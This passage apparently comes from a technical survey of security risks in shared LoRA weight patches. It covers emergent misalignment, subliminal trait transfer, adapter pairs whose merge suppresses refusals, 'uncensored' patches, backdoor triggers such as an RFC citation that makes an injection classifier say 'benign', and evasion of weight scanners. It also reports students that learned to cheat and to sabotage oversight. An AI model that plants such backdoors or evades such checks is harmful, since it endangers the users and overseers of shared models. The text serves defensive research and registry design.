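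The result doesn't justify a general rule against small adapters. On the 14-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of the same model, rates were about 2% or lower at every rank. Another comparison on the 32-billion model gave 3.4% at rank 32 instead of 5.1%. Full fine-tuning didn't protect against openly harmful medical advice, which produced misaligned answers about 22% of the time.

Tests of refusals may not reveal emergent misalignment. Rao and colleagues trained a rank-1 adapter for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice. The adapted model gave harmful answers to innocent questions, but its responses to harmful requests hardly changed. A patched model can therefore pass a refusal test and still give ordinary users dangerous answers, so the operators of a patch pool need to test for both weakened refusals and emergent misalignment.

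### Whether retraining repairs the damage

Some results suggest that misalignment is easy to reverse. In Wang and colleagues' tests, training on 200 harmless examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. Askin and colleagues found that training on good examples of almost any task brought the misalignment rate close to zero, even if the bad examples came from a different task.

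Rao and colleagues at first saw an even faster recovery, after just 40 examples, but their safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and further training on bad advice could misalign the repaired model again. Retraining may still work in many cases, but anyone who relies on it should test the repaired patch on new questions and with answers of different lengths.

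Some repairs can also worsen the problem they are meant to fix. Drake and Eberstadt tried to prevent misalignment by pushing the model away from the malicious pattern while training it on bad medical advice. The share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A careful reader might notice the bad examples that cause emergent misalignment, but in subliminal learning a model acquires a trait from data that doesn't mention it. Cloud and others (2025) instructed a teacher model to love owls, had it continue sequences of numbers, and removed any output that contained something other than numbers. A student model trained on the remaining sequences became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal.

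The effect is strongest when the teacher and student share a base model, and a simplified version of Cloud and others' mathematical argument helps to explain why. Suppose that the base model has weights θ, the teacher has θ + Δ, and the student starts at θ. For some input x, let g be the gradient of the model's output, which gives how much the output changes with each weight. If Δ is small, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about g·Δ. A training step that reduces this difference moves the student's weights by

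η(g·Δ)g

where η is a small positive number. Multiplying this step by Δ shows how far it goes in the teacher's direction:

η(g·Δ)² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the step never goes against the teacher's direction, whatever x is about. If the student started from different weights, it would have different gradients, and the result would no longer be a square.

Real training takes many steps and uses sampled text, so a student might not strictly need to share its teacher's base model to pick up the teacher's traits. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small open models and preferences for animals. They counted the runs in which the student was more likely than any control student to name the teacher's animal.

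| Relation between teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes of the same model family | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different model families | 14% | 2.5 points |

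All five results were statistically significant, but transfer was much weaker between different models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen models in either direction. It is therefore best to assume that strong transfer requires a shared base model and that using a different one gives partial protection.

Training a small adapter can transfer a teacher model's preferences more strongly than full fine-tuning. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher with a preference for cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning and 87% of the time with a rank-1 adapter. Developers often limit side effects with penalties that keep a patch close to the original weights, but these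 penalties also strengthened the transfer.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, had earlier found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks. Feng and colleagues correct this, finding that the smallest adapters showed the strongest transfer once the learning rate was tuned for each rank. Tang and colleagues also produced the effect with full fine-tuning, so it isn't limited to adapters.

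Nief and colleagues also found that a trained trait can depend on the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. They trained a Qwen model with its standard system prompt on data from a teacher model that loved wolves. At rank 32, the trained model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers with that prompt and 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training. A tester who used a different prompt from the patch's users could easily miss the trait.

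A preference for cats is harmless, and such tests can't always show what the student has learned. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student that names cats may have acquired the teacher's preference or only the concept of a cat. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, therefore tested more complex behaviour, using the same base model for teacher and student:

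- A teacher trained to count letters answered unrelated questions. A student trained on its answers improved from 27.3% to 59.8% at counting letters.
- A teacher had a backdoor that made it answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on its number sequences did so for 23.5% of prompts with such names and for none with men's names.
- A teacher cheated in every game of computer chess. A student trained on its number sequences tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% before training.

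The chess student also learned from the probabilities that the teacher gave to the 32 most likely tokens at each position in the text. These probabilities carry more information than finished text, and an ordinary shared dataset wouldn't include them. The letter-counting student learned only from finished text.

### What this means for members who build on each other's work

Members of a pool often work under the conditions that strengthen subliminal learning. Weight patches for Qwen3-8B, for example, all start from the same model, most are low-rank adapters, and a patched model can easily generate training data for the next patch.

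Suppose a member downloads a popular writing adapter, uses the patched model to write 20,000 practice answers, and trains a new adapter on them. If the writing adapter causes a bad habit in the model, the new adapter may reproduce part of it, even though every answer looks harmless. The pool could later withdraw the writing adapter, but the new one would remain, and nothing in its training data would reveal the problem.

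Contributors can pass on a trait without writing any training data. Feng and colleagues describe logit-linear selection, which transfers a preference only by choosing examples from an existing dataset. They also describe transfer through a teacher model's ordinary answers after filters have removed direct references to the preference. This second kind of transfer can cross model families, but the answers keep subtle traces that people and language models can often identify.

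Skills made from agents' records may also pass on bad behavior. Wang and colleagues found that training on records of cheating in real coding tasks did not cause broad misalignment but increased deception and sabotage of oversight. If a pool tests only whether patches complete their task, as the verifier in Parametric Skills does, it might collect patches that cause such behavior.

Each of these experiments covers one step from teacher to student, and the student usually acquired less of the trait than the teacher had. A trait might therefore fade as people build one patch on another, but it could also return whenever several members use the same popular teacher. Members can reduce the risk by generating training data with a model from another family. Askin and colleagues conclude that safety depends on the teacher's behaviour as well as the content of the data, so a member who reuses data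 needs to find out which model, with which patches, generated it.

### Safety after merging

Merging patches that are each acceptable can also produce an unsafe model. *LoRI* (2025) reports that merging ordinary adapters for language understanding, mathematics, programming and safety substantially reduced performance, with the largest drops in programming and safety.

Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026), in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, claim that "security composes, utility does not", which at first seems to contradict this. They studied a single model in which an operator can switch off parts of the weights for particular users, for example to withhold knowledge of hazardous biology. When they combined two such restrictions, the hazardous knowledge stayed suppressed on average, but the combination could damage other abilities.

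The security claim doesn't apply to shared patches because it assumes that users can only send requests and cannot change the weights, whereas loading a patch changes them. Vanagas and colleagues acknowledge that the restrictions don't withstand such changes.

Their explanation for the lost abilities does help with merging. Of 92 questions that the model answered correctly under each of two restrictions separately, it got three wrong when both applied. On those three, each restriction alone had reduced the right answer's lead over the wrong ones, and the two together eliminated it.

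Refusals could fail in the same way. Suppose that a model gives refusing a score 1.0 higher than complying with some harmful request, and that two patches each reduce this lead by 0.6. With either patch alone, the lead is 0.4 and the model refuses. If the effects simply add up, the merged model has a lead of

1.0 − 0.6 − 0.6 = −0.2

and it complies. A test that records only whether the model refused would pass both patches. Recording how close each model came to complying would give some warning.

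An attacker can exploit such interactions. Ding trained pairs of adapters, one for writing in Shakespeare's style and one for mathematics. A model still refuses harmful requests with either adapter alone, but merging the two suppresses its refusals. The table shows the share of HarmBench requests that got a harmful answer.

| Base model | No adapter | Style adapter | Mathematics adapter | Both merged |
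|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 3.1% | 4.6% | 1.5% | 47.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 11.5% | 10.5% | 4.0% | 68.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 5.6% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 60.5% |

On AdvBench, another set of harmful requests, the merged models gave unsafe answers 98% to 100% of the time according to one automatic judge and 80% to 91% according to another. Ding had used other AdvBench requests in training, so the HarmBench results are a better guide to how the models respond to new requests. The merged models scored within about a point of the originals on a test of general knowledge, so an ordinary check of usefulness would not have revealed the problem.

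This attack works only if someone merges the right pair of adapters. When Ding merged each of the Llama adapters with the unrelated coding adapter, the rates were 16.4% and 4.3%, compared with 16.0% for the coding adapter alone. But an attacker could describe the two adapters as a set and recommend using them together. As with entries in a shared memory, a hub can't check every combination, but testing the ones that publishers recommend would be a sensible start.

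A single faulty patch can also worsen an otherwise sound merge. In Aharon and colleagues' merging test, the drop in GSM8K score grew from 10.5 to 21.7 points when the four adapters included a defective one made for Llama 3. They measured mathematics, not safety, but the result supports checking each patch before merging and testing the merged model afterwards.

*LoRI* proposes a different kind of adapter that interferes less with others. A model made by merging these adapters nearly matched the single-task models and scored 86.6 on a safety test. A pool could benefit fully only if all its contributors made their patches this way.

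### Patches that remove safeguards openly

Some people publish adapters and merged models whose stated purpose is to remove refusals, often with labels such as "uncensored". These patches expose abilities the base model already has, but other patches could add hazardous abilities it lacks.

A safety evaluation of the base model doesn't cover the patched model, because it tests the original weights W, while the user runs W plus the patch Δ. Even if the base model refuses dangerous requests or lacks the knowledge to answer them, a patch can remove the refusals or add the knowledge.

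Even a small patch can greatly improve a particular ability. In a harmless example from Dubiński and colleagues, a rank-32 adapter trained directly on letter counting raised the accuracy of the base model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, from 27.3% to 97.6%. An evaluator who tested only the base model would have underestimated how well the patched model counts letters.

Developers sometimes try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model before releasing it. Vanagas and colleagues cite repeated findings that these attempts suppress the knowledge without erasing it, and later fine-tuning can recover it. Evaluators of open models therefore need to consider what a model could do after adaptation as well as what it does on release.

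Open adaptation also has substantial benefits. Someone with modest equipment can adapt a model to a small language or a specialized job and run it without sending private data to a company. Drake and Eberstadt trained adapters for a model with 32 billion parameters on one graphics processor, while full fine-tuning took eight processors of a more powerful type. Other people can use open weights to find safety problems and publish fixes.

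Some users have legitimate reasons to want fewer refusals, too. A security team may need to analyse malware, and a doctor may need frank information about overdoses. Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o without safety training to study how misalignment arises. But reducing refusals would help little with everyday requests. The three unmodified models in Ding's tests wrongly refused between 0.7% and 2.4% of ordinary requests, though these figures don't measure how often the models would refuse a doctor or a security analyst.

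Banning such patches from a pool could protect people who would otherwise install one by accident, especially if their agents choose patches automatically. It would not stop a determined person from making one for an open model or finding one elsewhere. A pool that accepts these patches could list them separately, require users to request them by name, and publish safety test results for the model with and without the patch.

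Merging can remove such labels. *Compress then Merge* (2026) warns that it also makes it harder to trace a model's behaviour to the adapter that caused it. The publisher of a merged model would therefore need to list any patch used in the merge that removes refusals, and test the merged model's refusals before releasing it.

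## Finding out what an unknown weight patch does

Tests for weakened refusals or emergent misalignment find only the problems the tester thought of. A registry that receives a stranger's weight patch often has just the file, the name of the base model and a short description, and has to work out what else the patch might do. It can analyse the numbers in the file, test the patched model's behaviour, or have the patched model or an agent describe the change.

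Dintakurthy Swadha, Shekar and colleagues (2026) tried all of these on compiled skills in *From LoRA to Language*. They wanted to reverse the conversion by using a patch and its base model to write out the skill document the patch came from. If that worked reliably, reviewers could read the document before anyone loaded the patch.

### Matching a patch to its description

Patches for different skills have very similar numbers. Among 20 patches from LatentSkill's hypernetwork, Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues found a mean cosine similarity of 0.88, so most of each patch is something that all of them share. If n patches have the same size and an average similarity of c, subtracting their mean leaves this share of each patch's squared size:

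(1 − c)(1 − 1/n)

With c = 0.878 and n = 20, the result is 11.6%, the same share the researchers measured. Only this remainder can distinguish one skill from another.

The researchers then turned the remainder into keywords. A language model's last layer converts the model's internal state into a score for every word, and the same layer can score the directions in which a patch pushes that state. The keywords are the highest-scoring words. Of each patch's top 40 keywords, 73% appeared in its own skill document and 11% in other documents.

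A score based on these keywords can indicate whether a patch matches its claimed skill. On 537 new patches, the score distinguished a patch's own document from the most similar other document with an AUC of 0.905. This means that a randomly chosen correct pair of patch and document would score higher than a randomly chosen incorrect pair about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

This check needs no training and doesn't run the patched model, so a registry could apply it to every upload. The registry would need enough patches made in the same way to calculate the mean. The check could catch a patch published under the wrong name, but it covers only the skill's subject, so it could miss individual instructions. If someone took a skill for sales emails and added a sentence about copying every message, the keywords would probably stay much the same.

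### A scanner trained on known backdoors

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to detect backdoors from a patch's weights alone. They made 13,300 adapters, with and without backdoors. The classifier takes the product BA for each adapted matrix and labels the adapter benign or backdoored.

It was 98% to 100% accurate on the types of attack it had trained on, but did much worse on others. The researchers trained it on one of four types and tested it on each of the other three. In 11 of the 12 combinations, accuracy was between 50% and 64%, where guessing would give 50%. Training on three types together raised accuracy on the fourth to between 90% and 95%.

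A classifier's performance also depends on the adapter's format. One trained on ordinary LoRA adapters scored 50% on AdaLoRA, a variant that changes the rank during training. A base model with matrices of a different size needs a new classifier.

As with scanners for skill packages, most of the classifier's alarms would be false if backdoors are rare. If 1% of adapters had backdoors and the classifier mislabeled 7% of those and 7% of the clean ones, only 12% of its alarms would be correct.

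Attackers can also adjust an adapter to avoid detection. Sun and colleagues tested an attacker who could train a copy of the classifier. At one setting, 65% of the altered adapters passed as benign, their backdoors still worked 79% of the time, and their accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at 97%. Larger changes let more adapters through but weakened the backdoors. The researchers emphasize this tradeoff, but a backdoor that works 79% of the time is still useful to an attacker. A registry that publishes its scanner should expect attackers to test their uploads on it first.

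### How one trigger became several

PEFTGuard learns from examples of backdoors, but the same poisoned data can produce different backdoors in different base models. Travis Lelle showed this in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* with adapters that classify prompts as prompt injections or benign requests. A company might use such an adapter to protect its agent.

Lelle added 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones. Each poisoned example was a prompt injection labelled "benign" that began by citing an internet standard, "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". An adapter for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on this data labelled every injection with this citation as benign. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7%, the same as a clean adapter's. The larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct needed fewer poisoned examples, with 15 giving an attack success rate of 96%.

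Lelle then tried dozens of other opening phrases, and repeated the experiment with another base model and another trigger.

| Base model and trained trigger | What set off the backdoor | What mostly did not |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, RFC citation | Citations of other RFCs (81–92%) | Similar citations of other standards (about 20%) |
| Llama 3.2 1B, RFC citation | Phrases starting with lowercase "per" (89–96%) | Phrases starting with other letters (6–10%) |
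| Qwen2.5-1.5B, claim of an administrator's authorization | The trained phrase (67–90%) and close variants (58–70%) | All other phrases (3% or less) |

The Llama figures exclude one of the three adapters, whose backdoor worked less than a third of the time. In the other two, even a nonsense phrase beginning with "perfunctory" set off the backdoor, because Llama's tokenizer splits that word into tokens, the first of which is "per". Qwen had learned to respond to the rare term "RFC", while Llama had learned from the same examples to respond to the common word before it, "per". Lelle can't yet explain the difference. Even a tester who knew the exact training trigger would not know everything that activates the backdoor.

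### Probes compared with weight scans

The same study compares two ways to find such backdoors. The behavioural method puts probe phrases in front of known prompt injections. For each phrase p, let r_p be the share of injections that the adapter labels benign. The tester calculates the mean of these rates and the gap

gap = max r_p − mean r_p

A large gap means one phrase is unusually effective, and a high mean suggests many phrases work. The weight scan calculates the size of BA for each adapted matrix, corrected for the matrix's dimensions, and measures how much these sizes vary across the adapter. This doesn't require running the model.

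| Adapters | Poisoned adapters caught by probes | AUC of the weight scan |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, some probes cite RFCs | 30 of 30 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, no probes cite RFCs | 25 or 26 of 30 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, some probes cite RFCs | 6 of 6 | 0.645 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, some probes cite RFCs | 3 of 3 | 0.556 |

The thresholds set on the smallest Qwen model worked unchanged on the other two models. The probes raised no false alarms, but the tests included only four clean adapters for that Qwen model and one for each of the others, so the false-alarm rate could still be high.

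The weight scan failed on the 7-billion-parameter model because training from different random starting numbers changed the measurement more than poisoning did. Poisoning shifted the measurement by about four times the usual spread among clean adapters on the smaller Qwen model, but by only a quarter of that spread on the larger one.

The threshold for rank-16 adapters also failed at other ranks, missing every poisoned rank-8 adapter and flagging every clean rank-32 one. Other weight statistics separated the Llama adapters perfectly, but that test had only three clean and three poisoned adapters. Lelle tried 19 scores, and with so few adapters, even a meaningless score had a one in ten chance of placing all the poisoned ones above, or all below, the clean ones.

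A registry would therefore need a set of known clean adapters for each base model and rank. It might also need a separate set for each task, since Lelle's adapters all did the same task and had nearly the same training data. Adapters on a public hub differ much more from one another, and those differences could hide the effect of a backdoor even on a small model.

The probes have a different weakness, which is that their results depend on whether they are related to the trigger. In the test with the administrator phrase, unrelated probes gave gaps of 0.019 to 0.031 for the three poisoned adapters and 0.029 for a clean one, so the gap could not distinguish them. The mean rate did slightly better, since it clearly exceeded its threshold for two poisoned adapters and was borderline for the third. With related probes the poisoned adapters were obvious, but the clean one had a gap of 0.031, above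 the original threshold of 0.025, and would have caused a false alarm.

These probes also require the tester to know what a wrong answer looks like. When an adapter only labels text as an injection or not, a missed injection is an error. A chat adapter has no fixed set of wrong answers, so the tester would have to recognize a biased recommendation among many reasonable ones.

### An alarm that runs with the model

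Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, avoid having to guess the trigger by monitoring the patched model while people use it. Their method, WeightWatch, starts by splitting the change to a weight matrix into simple parts:

Δ = Σ_i σ_i u_i v_iᵀ

Each part responds to inputs in direction v_i by pushing the output in direction u_i, with strength σ_i. WeightWatch takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. While the model processes ordinary requests, it records the lowest and highest cosine similarity between the model's internal state and each direction. It flags a request if any of these similarities falls outside the recorded range.

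WeightWatch flagged 93% to 100% of the responses to triggered prompts the first time it processed them, in nine set-ups that all had backdoors making a model comply with harmful requests. It flagged less than 1% of ordinary inputs. It was less reliable for models trained to forget a subject, detecting 36% to 95% of questions about that subject.

False alarms become rarer with use. If all the requests are of a similar kind, then after n − 1 ordinary requests, the chance that the next one sets a new highest or lowest value in a given direction is about 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. But each alarm also widens the recorded range, so an operator would have to act on the first alarm, because a second request with the same trigger might pass unnoticed.

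WeightWatch gives warnings about individual inputs, so a registry cannot use its results to label a file safe. WeightWatch is more useful to someone who has decided to run a patch and can stop a suspicious response. Reviewers can also use the directions to decide what to investigate before the patch is run. Zhong and Raghunathan used them on published chat models and found an unexpected emphasis on emoji and on prompts for Midjourney, an image generator.

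### Having the patched model write out its skill

None of these methods produces an account of a patch that a reviewer could read. Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues compared three "readers" that try to write one:

- One encodes all the numbers in the patch and learns to translate them into a document. It also receives the keywords and instructions that the next reader uses.
- Another writes the document from the patch's keywords and from instructions in other skills that a search program matched to the patch.
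- The third, the Executing Writer, loads the patch into its base model and adds a second small adapter that makes the patched model write the document itself.

If Δ_s is the patch for document s, θ the base model and φ the second adapter, the Executing Writer's training minimizes

L(φ) = −Σ log p_{θ+Δ_s+φ}(s | x)

over many pairs of patches and documents, where x is a request to write the skill document. Only φ changes in training. The researchers then tested the readers on patches for 37 other skills.

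A language model checked each result against a fixed list of the original document's key instructions. An instruction counted as 1 if the result stated it fully and ½ if only partly, so a result that stated three of ten instructions fully and two partly would score 40%.

A reader could score points by writing generic advice that suits many skills, so the researchers repeated each test with another skill's patch. A reader that relies on the patch should then score close to zero. The researchers also compared the readers with a baseline that copies the most similar document from the training collection.

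| Method | Runs the patched model? | Instructions recovered | With another skill's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the most similar document | No | 26.9% | Not tested |
| Translating the numbers | No | 22.7% | 22.5% |
| Keywords and matched instructions | No | 22.3% | 1.6% |
| Executing Writer, patch only | Yes | 38.7% | 1.5% |
| Executing Writer, patch and matched text | Yes | 43.7% | 1.3% |

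The first reader failed the wrong-patch test. It scored the same whichever patch it was given, because it had learned to rely on the accompanying text. By the researchers' measure, its translation of the patch's numbers supplied about one bit of information per 1,000 tokens, while naming one of the 11,000 training skills takes 13.4 bits. Running the patch worked better because the base model already contains the computation that turns those numbers into behaviour. A program that only examines the numbers has to learn that computation from a few thousand examples.

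A reviewer couldn't rely on the recovered documents alone, because they could omit a harmful instruction or include an invented one. Even the best reader missed more than half of the instructions, and 39% of what it wrote had no support in the original. The exact percentages are uncertain, since a second judging model gave the Executing Writer about 60%. The skills in these tests were not malicious, so the results don't show how often the method would recover a harmful instruction.

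The Executing Writer did much better on patches that the researchers had trained specifically to recite a skill document. It recovered 90% to 93% of the instructions in prose from rank-64 patches for 41 skills in a public benchmark. A company that publishes only the patch may therefore still reveal much of the text, which weakens LatentSkill's claim that converting private procedures into patches makes them less exposed.

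### Patches that never stored a text

The Executing Writer fails on patches trained only on behaviour. For the same 41 skills, Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues trained new patches much as Skill-to-LoRA does, using the base model's answers to about 240 requests per skill. The Executing Writer recovered 1% to 2% of the instructions from these patches. That is less than the roughly 8% it scored when given another skill's patch, so its results showed no sign of the skill.

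The patches still contained the skill, since loading one gave the base model 47% to 58% of the improvement that the full skill text gave. The documents recovered from the patches gave essentially none. The researchers also trained a writer on 45 behavioural patches from a smaller model. It recovered about 7% of the instructions for eight new skills, compared with 1% from wrong patches, but this difference could be due to chance.

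This limit matters more to a registry than the successes, because most shared adapters were trained on examples of good answers, not on a document describing them. The backdoors in LoRATK and in Lelle's experiments also came from training on examples. One patch could contain both a document it can recite and a behaviour learned from examples, so recovering a harmless document would not rule out a backdoor.

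Two other methods give short answers instead of whole documents. LoRAcles (De Schamphelaere and others, 2026) trains a model to answer questions about an adapter from its weights. Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues did not include it in their comparison, so their results don't show how often it errs. Diff Interpretation Tuning (Goel and others, 2026) trains a fine-tuned model to describe how it has changed. In a test by Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues, it identified a patch's hidden topic in 11 of 12 cases. With so few cases, the true success rate could be only about 62%. The test also doesn't measure how often the method would report a hidden topic in a patch without one.

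### An agent that compares two models

For behavioural patches, Dintakurthy Swadha and colleagues used a Claude agent that runs experiments. It could have the base model and the patched model play ALFWorld's household games, find the first step at which they acted differently, and query both about what they would do in a situation it chose. It then wrote a skill document based on the differences.

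To test whether the agent could find something it had no way to guess, the researchers trained two patches that each taught the model an arbitrary rule. One made the model check its inventory just before the winning action, and the other made it look around right after first picking something up. The patched models followed their rules in 87% and 85% of test games, respectively, and the base model never followed either rule.

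The agent's document stated the correct rule in 10 of 12 sessions and never stated the wrong one. In two other sessions, the agent had no patch but was given ten example games that followed the inventory rule, and it didn't mention the rule. It also found no rule in two sessions with only the base model. These control groups are very small, but comparing the models clearly gave the agent information it otherwise lacked.

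The agent did not need access to the weights for this, and the weights alone would have been little help. When the researchers converted the inventory patch's directions into words, "inventory" ranked first, but it also ranked first for an ordinary ALFWorld patch. The difference between the base and patched models' internal states was more specific, with "inventory" ranking first for the patch with that rule and 447th and 5,113th for the other two. However, the researchers chose which layer to examine after seeing the results, so a reviewer who didn't know the rule might miss it.

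A sensible description doesn't prove that the agent learned it from the patch. Given an ordinary ALFWorld patch, the agent wrote skills that raised the base model's success rate from 25% to 58%. Given a patch for an unrelated task, it wrote skills that still raised the rate to 52%, because a capable agent can work out good household routines for itself. The patch made a clear difference only when its behaviour was hard to guess. On a task that required converting software commands into an exact format, 21% of results were correct with skills from the right patch, and none were correct with skills from a wrong patch.

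The agent's documents can also be used for more than inspection. A skill it wrote from a patch for Qwen2.5-7B raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on ALFWorld from 5% to 55%, although the patch itself would not load on Llama. Part of the gain came from fixing invalid commands, which almost any skill would have done. Someone who has lost a patch's source text could still use this method to move some of the patch's behaviour to a new base model.

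### Why comparison can miss a rare trigger

The agent found the arbitrary rules because they appeared in most games. A backdoor may not affect any of the inputs in a test. Suppose that one part of a patch consists of a row a and a column b. For an input x, it adds

b(a · x)

to the output. If a · x is zero for every input in the test, this part adds nothing, and the model gives exactly the same answers as it would without it. More tests of the same kind would not reveal it. The numbers in a and b are still in the file, but they don't tell a reviewer which words would make a · x large. Real models have many layers and the product is rarely exactly zero, but a well-made backdoor can have almost no effect on ordinary inputs.

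If the trigger occurs in a share p of inputs, the chance that n random tests all miss it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If one in 100,000 inputs contains the trigger, 10,000 random tests have about a 90% chance (0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰) of missing it. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300,000 tests. At one second each, testing a single patch would take one machine three and a half days. An attacker can also choose a trigger phrase that nobody would write by accident, which random testing would practically never find.

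A backdoor that responds to more than its exact trigger is easier to find. If any RFC citation triggers it, and one in 2,000 inputs contains such a citation, 10,000 random tests have a 0.7% chance of including none. But the tester must also notice the wrong answer, which is harder because a useful patch also changes many answers for good reasons.

Choosing tests deliberately can help more than adding random ones. Lelle tried a program that searches for phrases that push a classifier towards the wrong label, and it separated three poisoned adapters from three clean ones. The test was too small to give an error rate, and someone has to tell the program which wrong answer to search for. Agents can also choose their own tests, but those in the ALFWorld study played only 416 single-model games across all the one-session runs. A rule that appeared in one game out of 100,000 would have had only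 a 0.4% chance of appearing in any of them.

### What a registry could check at upload

A registry could first check whether the file contains only numbers and names the right base model, and whether the patch is large enough to have an effect. These checks are quick and hard to misinterpret. For a compiled skill, it could also compare the patch's keywords with the published description. It could then run the base and patched models on the same requests, covering the advertised task, refusals and unrelated subjects, and publish the differences.

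Probes for common triggers and scanners for known backdoors would also be worthwhile, as long as the registry states which base models, ranks and attacks it calibrated them for. An alarm should prompt closer examination, not automatic rejection, because most alarms could be false. An agent could do part of that examination and write a report. The registry should also have the agent report on an unrelated patch with the same description. If the two reports are alike, the agent probably guessed their contents from the description.

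None of this would allow a registry to certify that a patch has no backdoor. If 10,000 random tests reveal no harmful behaviour, the registry can say with 95% confidence that such behaviour occurs in fewer than about 3 of 10,000 similar inputs. For a patch that handles 200,000 requests a day, that could still mean up to 60 harmful responses daily. The figure also applies only to inputs like those in the tests, and an attacker can send the trigger as often as they like.

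The registry also couldn't certify how the patch behaves on another base model, with a different system prompt or merged with other patches. It could publish the file's hash, the tests it ran, the number of inputs, the scanner versions and the results. Users could then decide whether that evidence is enough for their purpose, such as drafting text that a person will read or running an agent that can send email.

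## Provenance, signatures and responsibility for a patch

A registry's test results apply only to the exact file it tested, so anyone who relies on the results has to confirm that they downloaded the same file. If the patch later proves faulty, they also need to know who published it and what went into it.

### What each kind of evidence can show

A user of a shared patch needs to find out four separate things: whether the file is the one the publisher released, who the publisher is, what the publisher made the patch from, and whether it behaves as claimed.

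A hash identifies a file's exact contents. A signature ties that hash to somebody's account or key. A build attestation is a signed record of the inputs and steps that produced a file. A bill of materials lists the file's components, such as the base model and the training datasets. The developer ralphbean points out in *OMS model signature and other attestations* that signatures, attestations and bills of materials can all use the same signed format. A lineage test compares two models to infer whether they share an ancestor.

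| Evidence | Same file? | Who published it? | Made from what? | Behaves as claimed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Yes, if the hash comes from a source the user trusts | No | No | No |
| Signature | Yes | Yes, as an account or key | No | No |
| Build attestation | Yes, if it includes the file's hash | It identifies whoever ran the build | Yes, as far as the record goes | No |
| Bill of materials | Only if it includes the file's hash | Only if someone signed it | Yes, as declared by its author | No |
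| Lineage test | No | No | In part: it can link the patch to a known model | No |

The last column is "No" throughout because an attacker can sign a backdoored adapter and keep an accurate record of how they trained it, just as anyone else can. So evidence about how an adapter behaves has to come from testing and inspecting it.

### Signing and checking an adapter

In June 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published OMS, a common format for signing models. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that it works with several kinds of key. One option is to sign through a service called Sigstore, so publishers don't have to guard a long-term secret key.

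Suppose an adapter's folder contains its weights, its configuration file and a description. The publisher signs it in four steps:

1. A program calculates a SHA-256 hash of every file and lists the hashes in a manifest.
2. The publisher logs in to an existing account, and Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate that links the account to a new key.
3. The program signs the whole manifest with that key.
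4. Sigstore records the event in a public log, and the program saves the manifest, signature and certificate in a separate file next to the adapter.

The user downloads the folder and runs a program that recalculates every hash. The check fails if a file is missing, altered or added. The program then verifies the signature and compares the certificate with the identity and login service that the user expects. For its Granite models, IBM tells users to expect the address Granite.Preview@ibm.com and IBM's own login service.

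The user has to learn the signer's correct identity from somewhere other than the download. In the skills.sh campaign, the attacker used an organization name resembling Paperclip's. A signature from that organization would have been valid, and the check would have passed for a user who copied the expected identity from the attacker's page.

An adapter's signature also doesn't cover its base model, whose weights are in another repository. The signed configuration file normally gives only the base model's name, so the user has to verify the base separately. Checking the name can also reveal errors that a signature check would miss. Aharon and colleagues caught the adapter for the wrong Llama version by reading the base model's name in its configuration file.

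Some publishers sign only the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through templates and other files that people change after signing. Signing the whole release and checking it at run time would prevent the attack, but the paper reports that publishers on open hubs rarely do this.

### How many publishers sign

Some large companies now sign their models. NVIDIA uses OMS to sign every model it hosts in its NGC catalog. HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the OMS specification, says Google's Kaggle is adopting it. IBM still describes its model signing as experimental.

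Few ordinary contributors appear to sign their work, though the evidence is old. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found signed commits (recorded changes) in only 132 of 63,182 model repositories on Hugging Face, or 0.21%. In ordinary software, *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits. These figures aren't directly comparable because the first is a share of repositories and the second is a share of commits. Neither measures OMS signatures, and nobody appears to have published a count of signed adapters.

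Skill registries depend mainly on accounts and scans. OMS treats a release as a list of files, so a publisher could probably sign a skill package much as they would sign an adapter.

Hashing a 44 MB adapter takes a fraction of a second, so hashing time isn't a good reason to leave adapters unsigned. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) describes slow hashing as a problem for models of a terabyte or more. Inconvenience may matter more. In *A Longitudinal Study of Usability in Identity-Based Software Signing*, Kalu, Tran and colleagues (2026) warn that when tools are hard to use, people may set them up wrongly or skip the check.

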